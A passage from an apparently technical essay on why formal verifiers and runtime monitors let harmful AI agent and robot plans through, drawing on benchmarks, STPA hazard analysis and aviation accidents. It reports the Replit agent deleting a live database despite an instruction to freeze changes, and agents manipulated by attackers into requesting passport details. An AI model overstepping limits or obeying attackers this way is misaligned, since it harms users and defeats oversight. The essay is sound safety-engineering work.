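The rule for the reversers can be written as G(reversers_deployed → left_compressed ∧ right_compressed), and the aircraft never violated it. The crew could not override it. The specification had no rule requiring deployment, such as "if the aircraft is on the runway and the crew selects reverse thrust, the reversers deploy within one second". That rule would conflict with the existing one whenever the aircraft is on the runway with one shock absorber still extended. No shield can satisfy both, so the designers would have to decide which hazard is worse or find a better way to detect that the aircraft is on the ground.

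Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw attributed the accident to the crew's decisions, since they could still have abandoned the landing, and treated the braking logic as a factor that also affected their actions. It recommended that the manufacturer study an emergency override. It also estimated that the aircraft would have needed about 310 metres beyond the end of the runway to stop. The aircraft had travelled about 755 metres between the right gear first touching down and the left gear doing so. Earlier braking might therefore have made a difference, although the speed, the tailwind and the water all contributed.

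The same conflict can arise in software. LEANGUARD denies a call after any error, which is sensible for refunds. But if an agent is trying to report a fire and the address lookup fails, blocking the report could cause serious harm. A specification for such an agent needs rules about what must happen and by when, in addition to prohibitions.

### Free text and false readings

A rule can compare recipients, amounts and dates, but the body of an email is one long string whose meaning the rule can't check. Suppose a property manager's agent tells all tenants that a gas leak is fixed, when the engineer has only booked a visit. The call passes because the sender and recipients are correct. Pattern matching may find a credit card number in the text, but it will not detect that the reassurance is false. A calendar agent can also give away a medical appointment by explaining why someone is busy.

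Smith (1985) observed in *The Limits of Correctness* that telephone companies can model lines, connections and even usage patterns very well, but not the content of the conversations. Designers can sometimes avoid this problem by replacing free text with a fixed notice that the agent fills in. A formula can then require that the word "repaired" be sent only after someone has closed the work order. Otherwise a person or another language model has to read the message, which produces a judgement rather than a proof.

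Harm can also get through when a rule forbids it but a recorded value is wrong. If the child is crouching under the table where the camera can't see, the system records child_near(table) as false and the knife goes on the table. Smith recounts a case from the American missile warning system that better rules about attacks would not have prevented. An operator mistakenly loaded a training tape of a simulated Soviet attack onto a computer. That computer went into service automatically when the main machine had a problem, and for some tense moments people took the simulation for a real attack.

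The Warsaw accident is partly an example of this. In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin treats the braking description in the pilots' manual as a formal specification and lists its 30 variables. Eight of them represent the aircraft's surroundings or motion, and any of these can differ from the truth. At Warsaw the sensors did not register that the aircraft was on the runway. The left shock absorber was not yet fully compressed, so the shock absorber reading may well have been accurate, and the error was to treat "both compressed" as equivalent to "on the ground".

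Ladkin suggests giving each such condition two variables, one for the actual value and one for the sensed value. If the specification includes both on_ground and sensed_on_ground, a designer has a reason to ask what happens when they differ.

### The qualification problem

Most of these repairs add a variable, a rule or a precondition to a list. AI researchers ran into the trouble with such lists when they first tried to write common sense down in logic. In *Circumscription*, McCarthy calls it the qualification problem. To cross a river in a rowboat, a person needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. Each further condition makes the rule harder to apply, and anyone can still think of another.

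McCarthy illustrates this with an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two. A stubborn listener proposes walking to a bridge upstream, which the puzzle neither mentions nor rules out. Once the puzzle-setter excludes bridges, the listener suggests a helicopter. When told the intended solution, the listener objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it.

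McCarthy's proposal was to replace the long list by a single condition, that nothing prevents the action. For moving block x onto block y in situation s, it reads

(∀z. ¬prevents(z, move(x, y), s)) → on(x, y, result(move(x, y), s)).

Other sentences list known obstacles, such as something already lying on top of one of the blocks. Circumscription then adds the conjecture that these are the only obstacles. Conclusions reached this way are provisional because an extra premise can remove them, which never happens in ordinary logic. For example, learning that the boat has a leak removes the conclusion that it will get people across.

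McCarthy thought that giving the sea monster a very small probability would not solve the problem. People normally picture the ordinary situation before such possibilities occur to them, so they have nothing yet to assign a probability to. Similarly, a designer who estimates the risk of each hazard on a list makes no estimate for a hazard that isn't on it.

A verifier that accepts a plan because all listed preconditions hold relies on the same conjecture, though it is usually not labelled as one. McCarthy was concerned with whether an action works, and someone who forgets to require oars for the boat discovers the omission when they try to cross the river. When the missing condition concerns harm, the omission is harder to detect because the action still works. The robot puts the knife down and the log records success, so nothing in the run shows that a condition was missing.

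Completing the list of preconditions would make plans harder to verify. Thielscher (1996), in *Causality and the Qualification Problem*, uses McCarthy's example of a potato in a car's tail pipe, which stops the engine from starting. If "no potato in the tail pipe" were a strict precondition, the driver would have to inspect the pipe before every journey, and even then someone could put a potato in while the driver walks to the door. If a verifier denies whatever it can't confirm, every precondition added against a remote danger gives it another fact to check and another reason to block harmless work.

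Thielscher also shows that assuming as few obstacles as possible can give absurd results. Suppose someone puts a potato in the tail pipe and then tries to start the engine. We expect the potato to go in and the engine to fail, which involves one obstacle. But the potato could also fail to go in for no reason, letting the engine start, which also involves only one obstacle. To exclude this outcome, Thielscher assumes that there are no obstacles at the start and lets later actions cause them. This suits agents, whose earlier steps often create the danger in later ones.

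### The ramification problem

Even with a full list of preconditions, someone would still have to specify the effects. The ramification problem is how to account for indirect effects without writing all of them into every action.

In Thielscher's potato example, inserting the potato has one direct effect, pot, which means that a potato is in the pipe. A separate constraint, pot → clog, requires a pipe with a potato in it to be clogged. Right after the direct effect, the state contains pot but not clog, which breaks the constraint. Thielscher therefore adds a causal relationship, "pot causes clog", and applies such relationships one after another until the state satisfies all constraints. The model contains clog, the fact that matters to the driver, only after this step.

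The danger condition in the knife example is an indirect effect that someone attached by hand to one action. A causal relationship would be more general: on(knife, table) causes in_reach(knife, child) if child_near(table). With similar relationships for chairs, shelves and open drawers, the single rule G ¬in_reach(knife, child) would cover them all, including a drawer the robot left open. If the model includes the child's arrival as an event, a relationship triggered by that event could also cover a child who arrives later. This saves a lot of repetition, but someone still has to write down every way a knife can come within a child's reach.

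### Smith's argument about models

The qualification and ramification problems leave open the possibility that a patient enough designer might complete the description. Smith argued that no description is ever complete. He prepared his paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, and it begins with a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The people who assessed the threat held back, partly because Khrushchev was in New York at the time.

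Smith distinguishes the program, the specification, the model and the world. The model is a simplified picture of the world, and engineers write both the program and the specification in its terms. A proof of correctness shows that any system that follows the program will satisfy the specification. Because both are descriptions within the same model, Smith wanted to call the result "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". The proof does not show whether the model fits the world. Even if engineers had specified the 1960 system formally and proved it correct, Smith saw no reason to think they would have considered the moon.

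A specification can have gaps even when it covers only arithmetic. Smith asks for a program that takes a number C and returns A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, a program can return 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification but is useless. The obvious fix is to add A ≠ 1 and B ≠ 1, but a program can then return −1 and −14. The author can see from each failure what to add next, and with arithmetic this process ends fairly soon.

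A buyer might specify a refrigerator with a temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, a power limit of 200 watts, a cost below $100 and a volume of half a cubic metre. The buyer probably wouldn't think to add that it must not throw projectiles when someone opens the door. The specification is also too strict, because a good refrigerator will break the temperature rule if its owner unplugs it or puts a running toaster inside. People who read contracts fill in the missing requirements and exceptions using common sense, which a formal checker doesn't have.

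Smith gives a general reason why harmful plans pass these checks. A model must leave things out, or nobody could reason with it, but an action takes place in the actual world, where the omitted things can still have effects. The planner's model includes the knife's location and perhaps its owner, but not its sharp edge. Simulation has the same problem because it runs on a model of its own, so it cannot test whether that model fits the world.

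Smith wrote that verification could handle programs of at most several hundred lines. That limit disappeared long ago, but the argument about models doesn't depend on it. Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, made the same point in a later magazine column, quoted by the blogger egdaylight. She wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models" and that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements. If that is even roughly right, most of the harm comes from the gap between the specification and the world.

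Smith's argument rules out certainty that a model includes everything important, but it doesn't show how often something important is missing. Every model omits infinitely many things, and nearly all of them have no effect on safety. Smith also accepted that attempting a proof is useful because it forces engineers to spell out their model, which exposes many mistakes.

### When a bounded setting is enough

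A defender of verification can therefore reply that the specification doesn't have to describe the whole world, only the harms that matter where the system operates. Smith grants much of this. He writes that modelling is most likely to succeed in what the computer scientist Terry Winograd called systematic domains, where the relevant objects, properties and relations are clear in advance. His examples include warehouse inventories and the flight paths of landing aircraft.

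McCarthy's treatment of puzzles helps show when the reply holds. Someone who sets a puzzle can stipulate that there is no bridge, because a puzzle contains only the objects its author allows, but someone at a real river has to treat the same claim as a hypothesis. A bounded setting is one in which somebody can enforce the stipulation. If a warehouse robot works behind a locked fence and the operator controls which goods come in, a specification without a variable for children is reasonable, because the fence keeps them out. The verifier's guarantee then depends on the fence, so an assessor should inspect the fence as carefully as the rules.

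Traffic lights show both the strength and the limits of the reply. Bloem and colleagues gave three short rules for a junction, which cover its worst failures. Smith once saw the light for cross traffic turn green while a tractor was only halfway across a junction. A controller could let this happen and still obey all three rules, because none of them refers to a vehicle still in the junction. Engineers can fix this with a longer red phase or another sensor. Junctions are similar and change slowly, so what engineers learn at one is useful at thousands of others for years.

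The reply is weaker where a single surprise is intolerable, or where the setting changes faster than people can learn from it. Surprises can happen even in a narrow setting. The A320 had a short list of braking conditions, trained crews and a detailed manual, and the surprise was a fairly ordinary event, a landing with one wheel down first. A household robot works without the warehouse's fences, and an email assistant may meet new correspondents, attachments and tools every week. An assessor can ask who has to approve a change to the specification before a new tool, object or person comes within the agent's reach, because without that approval the list of harms that matter is a guess about what the agent will encounter.

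## Measuring how many harmful plans pass

Measuring how often harmful plans pass a verifier requires judging the same plans by a standard the verifier doesn't use. Studies that report "unsafe" actions often skip this step. *SAGE* (2026) describes a robot checker that blocks an action if its precondition is false, such as picking up an object before finding it or putting something into a closed container. The checker blocked 206 such actions across four language models and 38 tasks, which the paper calls its safety contribution. Some of those actions might have caused damage, but the count only measures how often the models broke the checker's rules. *SafeInferCom* (2026) also labels plans "unsafe" when a standard PDDL validator rejects them, though it states that this mostly means a failed precondition and that its guarantee doesn't cover omissions in the PDDL model.

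Son and colleagues came closer to measuring harm, because they wrote household hazards into the preconditions. About 400 of the 942 scenarios in their benchmark, EmbodyGuard, combine an innocent instruction with a hazard in the situation. All 13 models they tested correctly accepted all of these instructions, so any danger could only show up in the plans. The best model, OpenAI's o1, completed 44.75% of the tasks safely. Its plans left out a necessary step in 34% of the tasks and were malformed in another 12.25%. These models are now old, and the results don't show what an incomplete specification would let through, because a verifier with EmbodyGuard's preconditions would have rejected the plans with missing steps.

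### Dangers hidden from the planner

DESPITE, the benchmark with the knife and the child, separates the two standards. Zhang and colleagues built its tasks from household planning benchmarks, a database of social norms, and records of injuries treated in American emergency departments. A language model drafted each task, planning software checked it, and at least one person reviewed it. The reviewers rejected about a third of the tasks they reviewed.

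The 23 models planned without seeing the danger conditions. A verifier that knows only the preconditions and the goal accepts every feasible plan, so the dangerous share of feasible plans is also the share of its approvals that are dangerous. If F is the share of tasks with a feasible plan and S the share with a plan that is both feasible and safe, this equals 1 − S/F. Five models produced feasible plans for more than 90% of the tasks:

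| Model | Feasible plans (F) | Dangerous share of feasible plans |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, highest reasoning effort | 99.5% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 26.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6% | 28.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, with reasoning | 99.3% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 51.8% |

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the planner, such a verifier would reject 7% of the plans, and more than half of those it accepted would be dangerous.

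These figures come from 1,044 tasks that Zhang and colleagues selected because seven models had found them difficult, so they probably overstate the danger in an average task. The proprietary models were the versions available in November 2025 and have since been replaced. The figures are also biased downward, because DESPITE counts a plan as safe if it hurts somebody in a way that its written list of danger conditions doesn't describe.

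A better planner can get more dangerous plans past the same verifier. Without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp found feasible plans for 51.4% of the tasks, and 63.1% of those plans were dangerous. The verifier stopped many other dangerous plans only because they didn't work. With reasoning, the model found feasible plans for nearly all tasks, and the dangerous share fell to 43.3%. But more plans were feasible, so the share of all tasks that ended in a feasible, dangerous plan rose from 32.4% to 43.0%.

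Making models larger improved their ability to plan much more than their ability to avoid danger. To measure the two separately, Zhang and colleagues ran each plan with every precondition forced to be true and recorded whether it avoided danger. The 18 open-source models, which range from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, avoided danger in 38% to 57% of tasks, while their rate of feasible plans ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%. GPT-5 and the two Gemini models in the table avoided danger in 71% to 81% of tasks, but the developers publish too little about how these models were trained to explain the difference.

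### Social norms and bystander objects

Models had particular trouble with what Zhang and colleagues call normative dangers, such as invading someone's privacy or breaking a social norm. About 13% of GPT-5's feasible plans were dangerous in tasks with a physical danger, compared with 36% in tasks with a normative one. Harder planning doesn't explain the difference, since the normative tasks need shorter plans on average (4.3 actions, compared with 5.2).

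Zhang and colleagues explain that physical dangers usually appear as a change a sensor could detect, such as a spill or a collision, so a safe plan often just adds a sensor check or adjusts a setting. No sensor detects that a conversation is private or that this is a bad moment to interrupt, so the planner has to infer consent, timing or social context from the rest of the description. A person writing rules faces much the same problem, because a rule about consent needs a variable for consent and some way to set it.

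Models also produced unsafe plans for tasks that endangered something other than a person or the robot itself. At least one of seven models did so on 74.1% of these tasks, compared with 65.2% of tasks that endangered a person. Typical harms are knocking into a neighbouring object or contaminating a nearby surface. These objects play no part in the goal, so a planner can finish the task without considering them. A designer who chooses state variables by starting from the task can easily leave them out too.

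Most DESPITE tasks offer few actions beyond those the robot needs, which is unrealistic. When Zhang and colleagues added between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to 50 tasks, the rate of safe, feasible plans fell by 18.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5-mini still produced feasible plans almost every time, but its rate of safe plans fell by 22.9 points. Nearly all of the additional unsafe plans would have passed a check of preconditions and goals.

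### Newer tests for robots

Newer benchmarks use more crowded scenes. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) has an average of 12 potential hazards and 96 objects in each household scene. About five of the hazards can occur during the task, such as microwaving a plate with a metal spoon on it, and about seven can occur afterward, such as a stove burner left on. A simulator checks every step and the final state.

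Models were good at judging single actions. Gemini 3 Pro recognised 99.2% of the unsafe ones, but it also called 22.7% of the safe ones unsafe. When planning whole tasks, it completed 78.19% of them safely, and every other model stayed below 65%. The remainder includes failed tasks as well as dangerous ones, and some hazards are as minor as an open cabinet. Still, a model that can spot a hazard when asked may not avoid it while planning. Farag and colleagues published in October 2026, but the models they tested are no newer than those in DESPITE.

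*LEASH* (2026) covers more recent models. It puts a gate between a planner and a robot, with a separate reviewer that is a language model in one configuration. Between 25 and 33 unsafe actions passed the gate with GPT-6 Luna as the planner, and 13 passed with Gemini 4 Argon. These are counts rather than rates, and they don't come from a formal verifier, so they are weak evidence of how DESPITE's percentages have changed. But they show that some models of late 2026 still propose harmful actions and that a gate can let those actions through.

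### Flagged episodes under LEANGUARD

Sankar and colleagues tested software agents by running five Qwen models on 278 customer-service tasks without a guard, with LEANGUARD refusing without explanation, and with LEANGUARD explaining its refusals. In addition to a conformance measure, they report a second assessment, in which the largest of the five models judged whether any executed call had broken the company's English-language policy.

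| Condition | Formally forbidden calls executed | Episodes flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | at least 33 | 131 of 1,346 (9.7%) |
| LEANGUARD, bare refusal | 0 | 75 of 1,346 (5.6%) |
| LEANGUARD, with explanation | 0 | 88 of 1,349 (6.5%) |

It would be wrong to conclude that rules were missing in 5.6% or 6.5% of episodes. Sankar and colleagues audited the 88 flagged episodes in the last row and sorted the 97 calls that the judge objected to:

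| What the objection concerned | Did the formal policy have a rule? | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to an action that needs confirmation | yes | 38 |
| Facts that the judge couldn't see | yes | 22 |
| Order in which the agent handled requests | no | 14 |
| Transfer to a human employee | no | 11 |
| Consent to an action without a confirmation rule | no | 7 |
| Other | no | 2 |
| A call that only read data | – | 3 |

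The 22 calls in the second row look like errors by the judge. Most activated phone roaming, which LEANGUARD allowed because its records showed the line was abroad. The 38 consent disputes are harder to classify. LEANGUARD had a matching confirmation on record for each, but some of those records were wrong, so some of these calls were probably real violations caused by false evidence. An additional rule would not have prevented those violations.

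That leaves 34 calls for which no rule existed. Of these, 14 involve the order of requests, which the company's English policy doesn't regulate either, so they aren't gaps in the formal version. The other 20 occurred in at most 19 episodes, or about 1.4% of the total. This is a rough estimate of how often the judge detected a missing rule. The audit didn't cover the 1,261 episodes the judge passed, so how often it missed one is unknown. The judge also checked for breaches of policy rather than harm, and transferring a customer too early mostly wastes time.

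A second experiment by Sankar and colleagues measured harm more directly, by whether attackers succeeded in manipulating the agent. Under LEANGUARD, 289 of 6,051 scored attacks succeeded. In 158 of these the agent made no tool call that LEANGUARD admitted, and in the other 131 it only read data. All the calls the agent executed in the 289 attacks conformed to the specification. The harm was in its replies, which LEANGUARD doesn't check. For example, the agent requested passport details under a pretext.

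### Generic rules on recorded runs

The designers of LEANGUARD wrote separate rules for each company policy. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested whether a few general rules could work across many applications. Their five rules require an earlier approval before an agent deletes something, switches off a protection, commits money, sends data out, or changes a device or its configuration. The one for deletion is

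G ∀a (destructive(a) → ◆approved(a)),

where ◆ means "at some earlier time". They didn't run any agents. Instead, they replayed recordings from existing benchmarks through a monitor that reports when a rule is broken.

In recordings of GPT-4o from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on software agents, at least one of the five rules fired in 1,354 of the 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%). The other 577 attacks broke none of the rules. The rules also fired on 36 of 123 ordinary runs (29.3%). Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the rules are suited to selecting runs for human review but not to blocking actions.

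The false alarms are largely due to the recordings. Each AgentDojo run contains only one user message, which states the task at the start. The user therefore cannot approve an action that the agent proposes, so approved(a) is always false and the deletion rule becomes "never delete anything". In effect, the monitor just looks for risky types of action. In the banking tasks, where ordinary customers also move money, it fired on 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. In the travel tasks, where agents rarely pay or send anything, the figures were 16.5% and 11.1%.

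The recordings also have no timestamps, only the order of calls, so a rule such as "the approval must be less than 24 hours old" can't be evaluated on them. Better software for extracting approvals would not help with AgentDojo, because the approvals never took place. In τ-bench, agents have to ask customers before changing anything. Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 τ-bench recordings and found that the customer gave explicit permission before the change in 52.5% of them.

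A more specific rule performs better where a recording does contain useful history. One version of the payment rule fires only if the recipient has never appeared in the account's earlier records. On the banking tasks, this version reduced false alarms from 44.0% to 24.0% of ordinary runs, but it also detected fewer successful attacks, 70.0% instead of 79.2%. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 GPT-4o runs, but across 700 ordinary banking runs from many models, the new rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

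The five generic rules could not reliably detect harm done through text. On R-Judge, a collection of agent records in which much of the harm consists of bad advice or disclosed information, they fired on 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. A replay also can't show whether an agent would have behaved differently if a monitor had actually blocked it.

### Damage through permitted calls

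Agents have also caused damage with permitted calls outside benchmarks. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, reported on X that Replit's coding agent had deleted the live database of an app he was building with it, even though he had told it to make no more changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The hazard was a familiar one, but the agent had access to the database and the freeze existed only as an English instruction, so no technical control prevented the deletion. Lemkin restored the data, and Replit began separating development databases from live ones.

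Errors in a database can be harder to notice than its deletion. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied an airline's tools that carry out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbids. In 78% of the failures of an agent running on GPT-4o mini, the database ended up wrong but no tool reported an error. Anyone relying on error messages would have counted these runs as successes. The researchers found the failures because the benchmark compares the final database with the correct one.

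### A measurement procedure

An assessor can measure the gap for a particular verifier by giving every plan two labels. The verifier supplies the conformance label by accepting or rejecting the plan. The harm label has to come from people or tests that know the surroundings but don't know the verifier's decision or its rules. The assessor should run the agent on tasks like those it will do in use, keep the rejected plans as well as the accepted ones, and count four groups:

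| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Plan is harmful | a | b |
| Plan is harmless | c | d |

The labels disagree in groups a and d, so the overall disagreement rate is (a + d)/(a + b + c + d). This single number gives a poisoned child the same weight as a delayed baggage request, so the assessor should also report three others:

- a/(a + c), the harmful share of accepted plans
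- a/(a + b), the accepted share of harmful plans
- d/(c + d), the rejected share of harmless plans

For GPT-5 on DESPITE, a is about 193 and c about 846, which gives the 18.6% in the table above. The AgentDojo recordings have a = 577, b = 1,354, c = 87 and d = 36. The rules therefore missed 29.9% of the successful attacks and fired on 29.3% of the ordinary runs.

The AgentDojo counts can't be used in the same way to estimate the harmful share of accepted plans. The formula gives 87% only because the benchmark contains far more successful attacks than ordinary runs. If one run in 1,000 were harmful and the other two rates stayed the same, about one accepted run in 2,400 would be harmful. An assessor who uses difficult or hostile tasks therefore needs a separate estimate of how common such tasks are in practice.

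The harm label is the most expensive part, and people seem better at supplying it than language models. *EMBGuard* (2026) compared four people with several models on robot scenarios. The people scored 85.6 at judging potential risk and 63.6 at identifying the hazard, while GPT-5.1 scored 55.5 and 31.9. People miss hazards too, so *a* is probably an undercount even with human labels. The labellers should see the whole run, including messages, because the final state alone can look correct, as the database did in the airline task where an agent upgraded a booking to make it cancellable.

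Rejected plans need checking too, because a good average result can obscure a bad rule. Reddy and colleagues compared every call that their hand-written rules had blocked with a correct solution of the task. The cancellation rule had blocked 161 calls, all correctly, but the baggage rule had blocked 42, including 40 that the agent should have made. Four rules together, including these two, had raised task success from 29.6% to 42.0%, so the overall result did not reveal the baggage rule's errors.

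If labellers find no harm in n randomly chosen accepted plans, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate of harmful plans among accepted plans is roughly 3/n. Finding 300 harmless plans is therefore compatible with a rate of 1%. At that rate, an agent that carries out 1,000 accepted plans a day would carry out about ten harmful ones.

Finally, a second person should examine every disagreement and a random sample of the plans on which the labels matched. The disagreements need checking because many in the LEANGUARD audit came from the judge, and only the random sample can reveal harms that both the verifier and the first labeller missed. For each confirmed harm that the verifier accepted, the reviewer should record whether the cause was a missing variable, a missing rule, a false reading or free text.

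## Finding unsafe actions with a hazard analysis

Designers can use a hazard analysis to look for missing rules before they build anything, whereas comparing a verifier's decisions with harm labels reveals a missing rule only after the agent has proposed a harmful plan. In a hazard analysis, they start from the outcomes they want to prevent and work back to the actions that could cause them. STPA is suitable because it lists unsafe control actions, each with the context that makes it dangerous, and a verifier's rules need both the action and the context.

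### Accidents without a failure

The premise of STPA is that an accident can happen even when every part of a system works as designed. One example in Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* is the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. The lander had sensors in its legs to detect touchdown, so that the software could shut off the engines immediately. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the movement made the sensors signal a landing. This was normal behaviour for the sensors, but the software requirements didn't mention it, so the software shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

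In a less serious case, a car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' motion triggered the device. The customers could not drive off at the other end, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

*An STPA Primer* (Leveson, 2013) calls these component interaction accidents, as opposed to component failure accidents. The knife plan from DESPITE is the same kind of case, because the robot's hand, camera and planner can all work properly while the robot leaves a knife on a table beside a child.

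### Fault trees and failure modes

Two older methods, fault tree analysis and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), focus on failures. To build a fault tree, an analyst starts with an unwanted event and splits it into possible causes, joined by AND if all are necessary and by OR if any one is enough. For the robot, the unwanted event might be "the knife falls on a child". This requires a child under the arm AND a dropped knife, and the robot may drop the knife because the hand loses power OR because a finger breaks. If the three basic events are independent and have probabilities c, p and f, the probability of the accident is c(p + f − pf).

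In FMEA the analyst works in the opposite direction, listing each component, the ways it can fail, and the effects of each failure. One row for the robot might be "drawer rail; bends; drawer stays open".

Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, accepts that fault trees have been very successful for physical parts with well-known ways of failing. But a component counts as failing only when it doesn't operate according to its specification, so one with a bad specification can cause harm without failing. Analysts sometimes add a box labelled "software error" to the tree, but a programmer can't tell from that what to change. Analysts using FMEA also spend time on failures that endanger nobody, such as a broken loudspeaker.

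Thomas (2024) reports in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* that the Polar Lander's software had no rule against shutting off the engines without an active landing signal, and that the safety assessment, which relied on failure-based methods, missed the omission. Thomas helped develop STPA, and trials comparing it with failure-based methods are better evidence than single cases chosen by its developers.

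### Losses, hazards and the system boundary

STPA has four steps. Analysts define the losses and hazards, model the control structure, identify the unsafe control actions, and work out the scenarios that could lead to them. As an example, suppose the robot with the knife works in a home with a three-year-old and puts kitchen things away when an adult asks. The losses, hazards and numbers below are illustrative.

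The people with a stake in the system decide which losses matter. The parents might choose two:

- L-1: Someone is injured.
- L-2: Kitchen work doesn't get done.

Next, the analysts draw the system boundary. Leveson and Thomas advise putting inside it the things that the designers have some control over. Here, these are the robot, its software and cameras, the knife, the table and the drawer. The child is outside, so "a child is in the kitchen" is not a hazard, and neither is "the robot is holding a knife", which the job requires. Three states that the designers do want to prevent are:

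- H-1: A knife that the robot has put down or exposed is within a child's reach. [L-1]
- H-2: The robot moves a knife within 50 cm of a child. [L-1]
- H-3: An adult who needs a knife from the robot doesn't get it. [L-2]

The labels in brackets link each hazard to a loss. H-3 is there because a robot that refuses to handle knives would avoid the other two hazards but be useless in a kitchen.

Leveson and Thomas recommend keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards, since gaps are hard to see in a long one. They also warn against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard. "The robot uses a knife unsafely," for example, doesn't specify which states to avoid. A hazard shouldn't name a component either. "The gripper slips" describes one possible cause of a hazard, and analysts who start from it may overlook others.

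Reversing a hazard gives a constraint on the system. H-1 becomes "no knife that the robot has put down or exposed may be within a child's reach". A second kind of constraint covers what to do if the hazard occurs anyway. If a child can reach a knife, the robot must detect this and either remove the knife or alert an adult. The second kind matters when the child comes in after the robot has put the knife down, because it is too late to block the action.

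### The control structure

A control structure is a diagram of who or what controls what. Each controller sends control actions down to the thing it controls and receives feedback from it. A controller chooses its actions using a decision procedure and a process model, which is its representation of the thing it controls and the surroundings. A person's process model is a mental model, while a language-model planner's is the description of the kitchen that it works from.

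From top to bottom, the robot's control structure is as follows:

- The adult gives the planner instructions and can tell it to stop. The adult can see the kitchen and hears the robot's spoken reports.
- The planner sends actions such as MOVE_TO, PLACE_ON, OPEN, PLACE_IN and CLOSE to the motion controller, which reports "done" or "failed". At the start of each plan, the camera software sends the planner a list of people and objects with their positions.
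- The motion controller sends commands to the motors and receives joint angles and grip force.
- The physical process at the bottom consists of the arm, the hand, the knife, the table and the drawer.

The planner's process model contains the positions of the knife and the child, whether the drawer is open, and whether an adult is waiting for the knife.

Each arrow in the diagram means only that a message can travel that way. The message may be late or wrong, and the recipient may not act on it. Drawing the arrows can still expose flaws. In this design, the planner receives no information about the child after a plan starts, and the motion controller, which moves the blade, never receives information about people.

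A shield would sit between the planner and the motion controller. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to record an unsafe control action even if a safeguard should stop it, because the safeguard might not work or might not fit the situation. The list of unsafe actions must include even those that analysts expect the shield to catch, because the shield's rules come from that list.

### Unsafe control actions

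For each control action, analysts ask how it could lead to a hazard in one of four ways:

1. The controller doesn't provide it.
2. The controller provides it.
3. The controller provides it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The controller stops it too soon or applies it for too long. This applies only to actions that last for some time.

Each answer becomes a statement with five parts: the source, the type, the control action, the context and a link to the hazard. In "the planner / provides / PLACE_ON(knife, table) / when a child is near the table / [H-1]", slashes separate the five parts. The other statements for the planner follow the same pattern:

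| No. | Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCA-1 | Provided | The planner provides PLACE_ON(knife, table) when a child is near the table. | H-1 |
| UCA-2 | Provided | The planner provides PLACE_ON(knife, table) when a child is elsewhere in the home and no adult is waiting for the knife at the table. | H-1 |
| UCA-3 | Not provided | The planner doesn't provide CLOSE(drawer) when a knife is in the open drawer and a child is in the home. | H-1 |
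| UCA-4 | Too early | The planner provides OPEN(drawer) before the robot is ready to put the knife in, when other knives are in the drawer and a child is near. | H-1 |
| UCA-5 | Too late | The planner provides CLOSE(drawer) more than 2 seconds after the robot puts the knife in, when a child is near. | H-1 |
| UCA-6 | Stopped too soon | The planner stops CLOSE(drawer) before the drawer is shut, when a knife is in it and a child is in the home. | H-1 |
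| UCA-7 | Applied too long | The planner continues MOVE_TO(table) with a knife in the robot's hand when a child has stepped into its path. | H-2 |
| UCA-8 | Not provided | The planner doesn't provide PLACE_ON(knife, table) when an adult is waiting for the knife at the table and no child is near. | H-3 |

The drawer plan from DESPITE avoids UCA-1 but could still involve UCA-3, UCA-4, UCA-5 or UCA-6. UCA-3 is the shortened plan that leaves the knife in an open drawer, which the benchmark's single danger condition would allow. A verifier can't prevent UCA-3 or UCA-8 just by blocking actions, and the same is true of the late braking at Warsaw.

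The context must describe the actual situation at the time of the action. "The planner puts the knife on the table when it wrongly believes the child has left" includes a reason for the mistake, which belongs in the fourth step. "The planner puts the knife on the table and the child gets cut" states the result but omits the condition that made the action dangerous, so nobody could turn it into a rule.

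Leveson and Thomas state that the four types are provably complete. Some have subtypes. For an action with an adjustable amount or direction, for instance, analysts should ask whether the amount could be too large or too small, or the direction wrong. But the types are complete only as a list of the ways an action can go wrong. An analyst can consider all four for every action and still not think of a child who climbs on a chair to reach the back of the table.

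### Loss scenarios

An unsafe control action describes what must not happen, and a loss scenario explains how it could happen anyway. Thomas's 2024 procedure sorts scenarios into four classes:

- The controller receives correct information but makes an unsafe decision.
- The controller receives wrong or late information, or none at all.
- The controller gives the right command, but the command doesn't reach the process properly.
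- The command arrives, but the process doesn't respond as it should.

DESPITE provides many examples in which models made an unsafe decision even though Zhang and colleagues had correctly told them that the child was near the table.

In **Scenario A**, stale perception leads to UCA-1. The planner receives the list of people at 10:00:00, when the child is in the hallway. It decides to put the knife on the table, where an adult is waiting. The robot needs eight seconds to get there, and the child follows it, out of view of the forward-facing camera. At 10:00:08 the planner's process model still has the child in the hallway, so the planner commands the robot to put the knife down, which leaves the knife within the child's reach.

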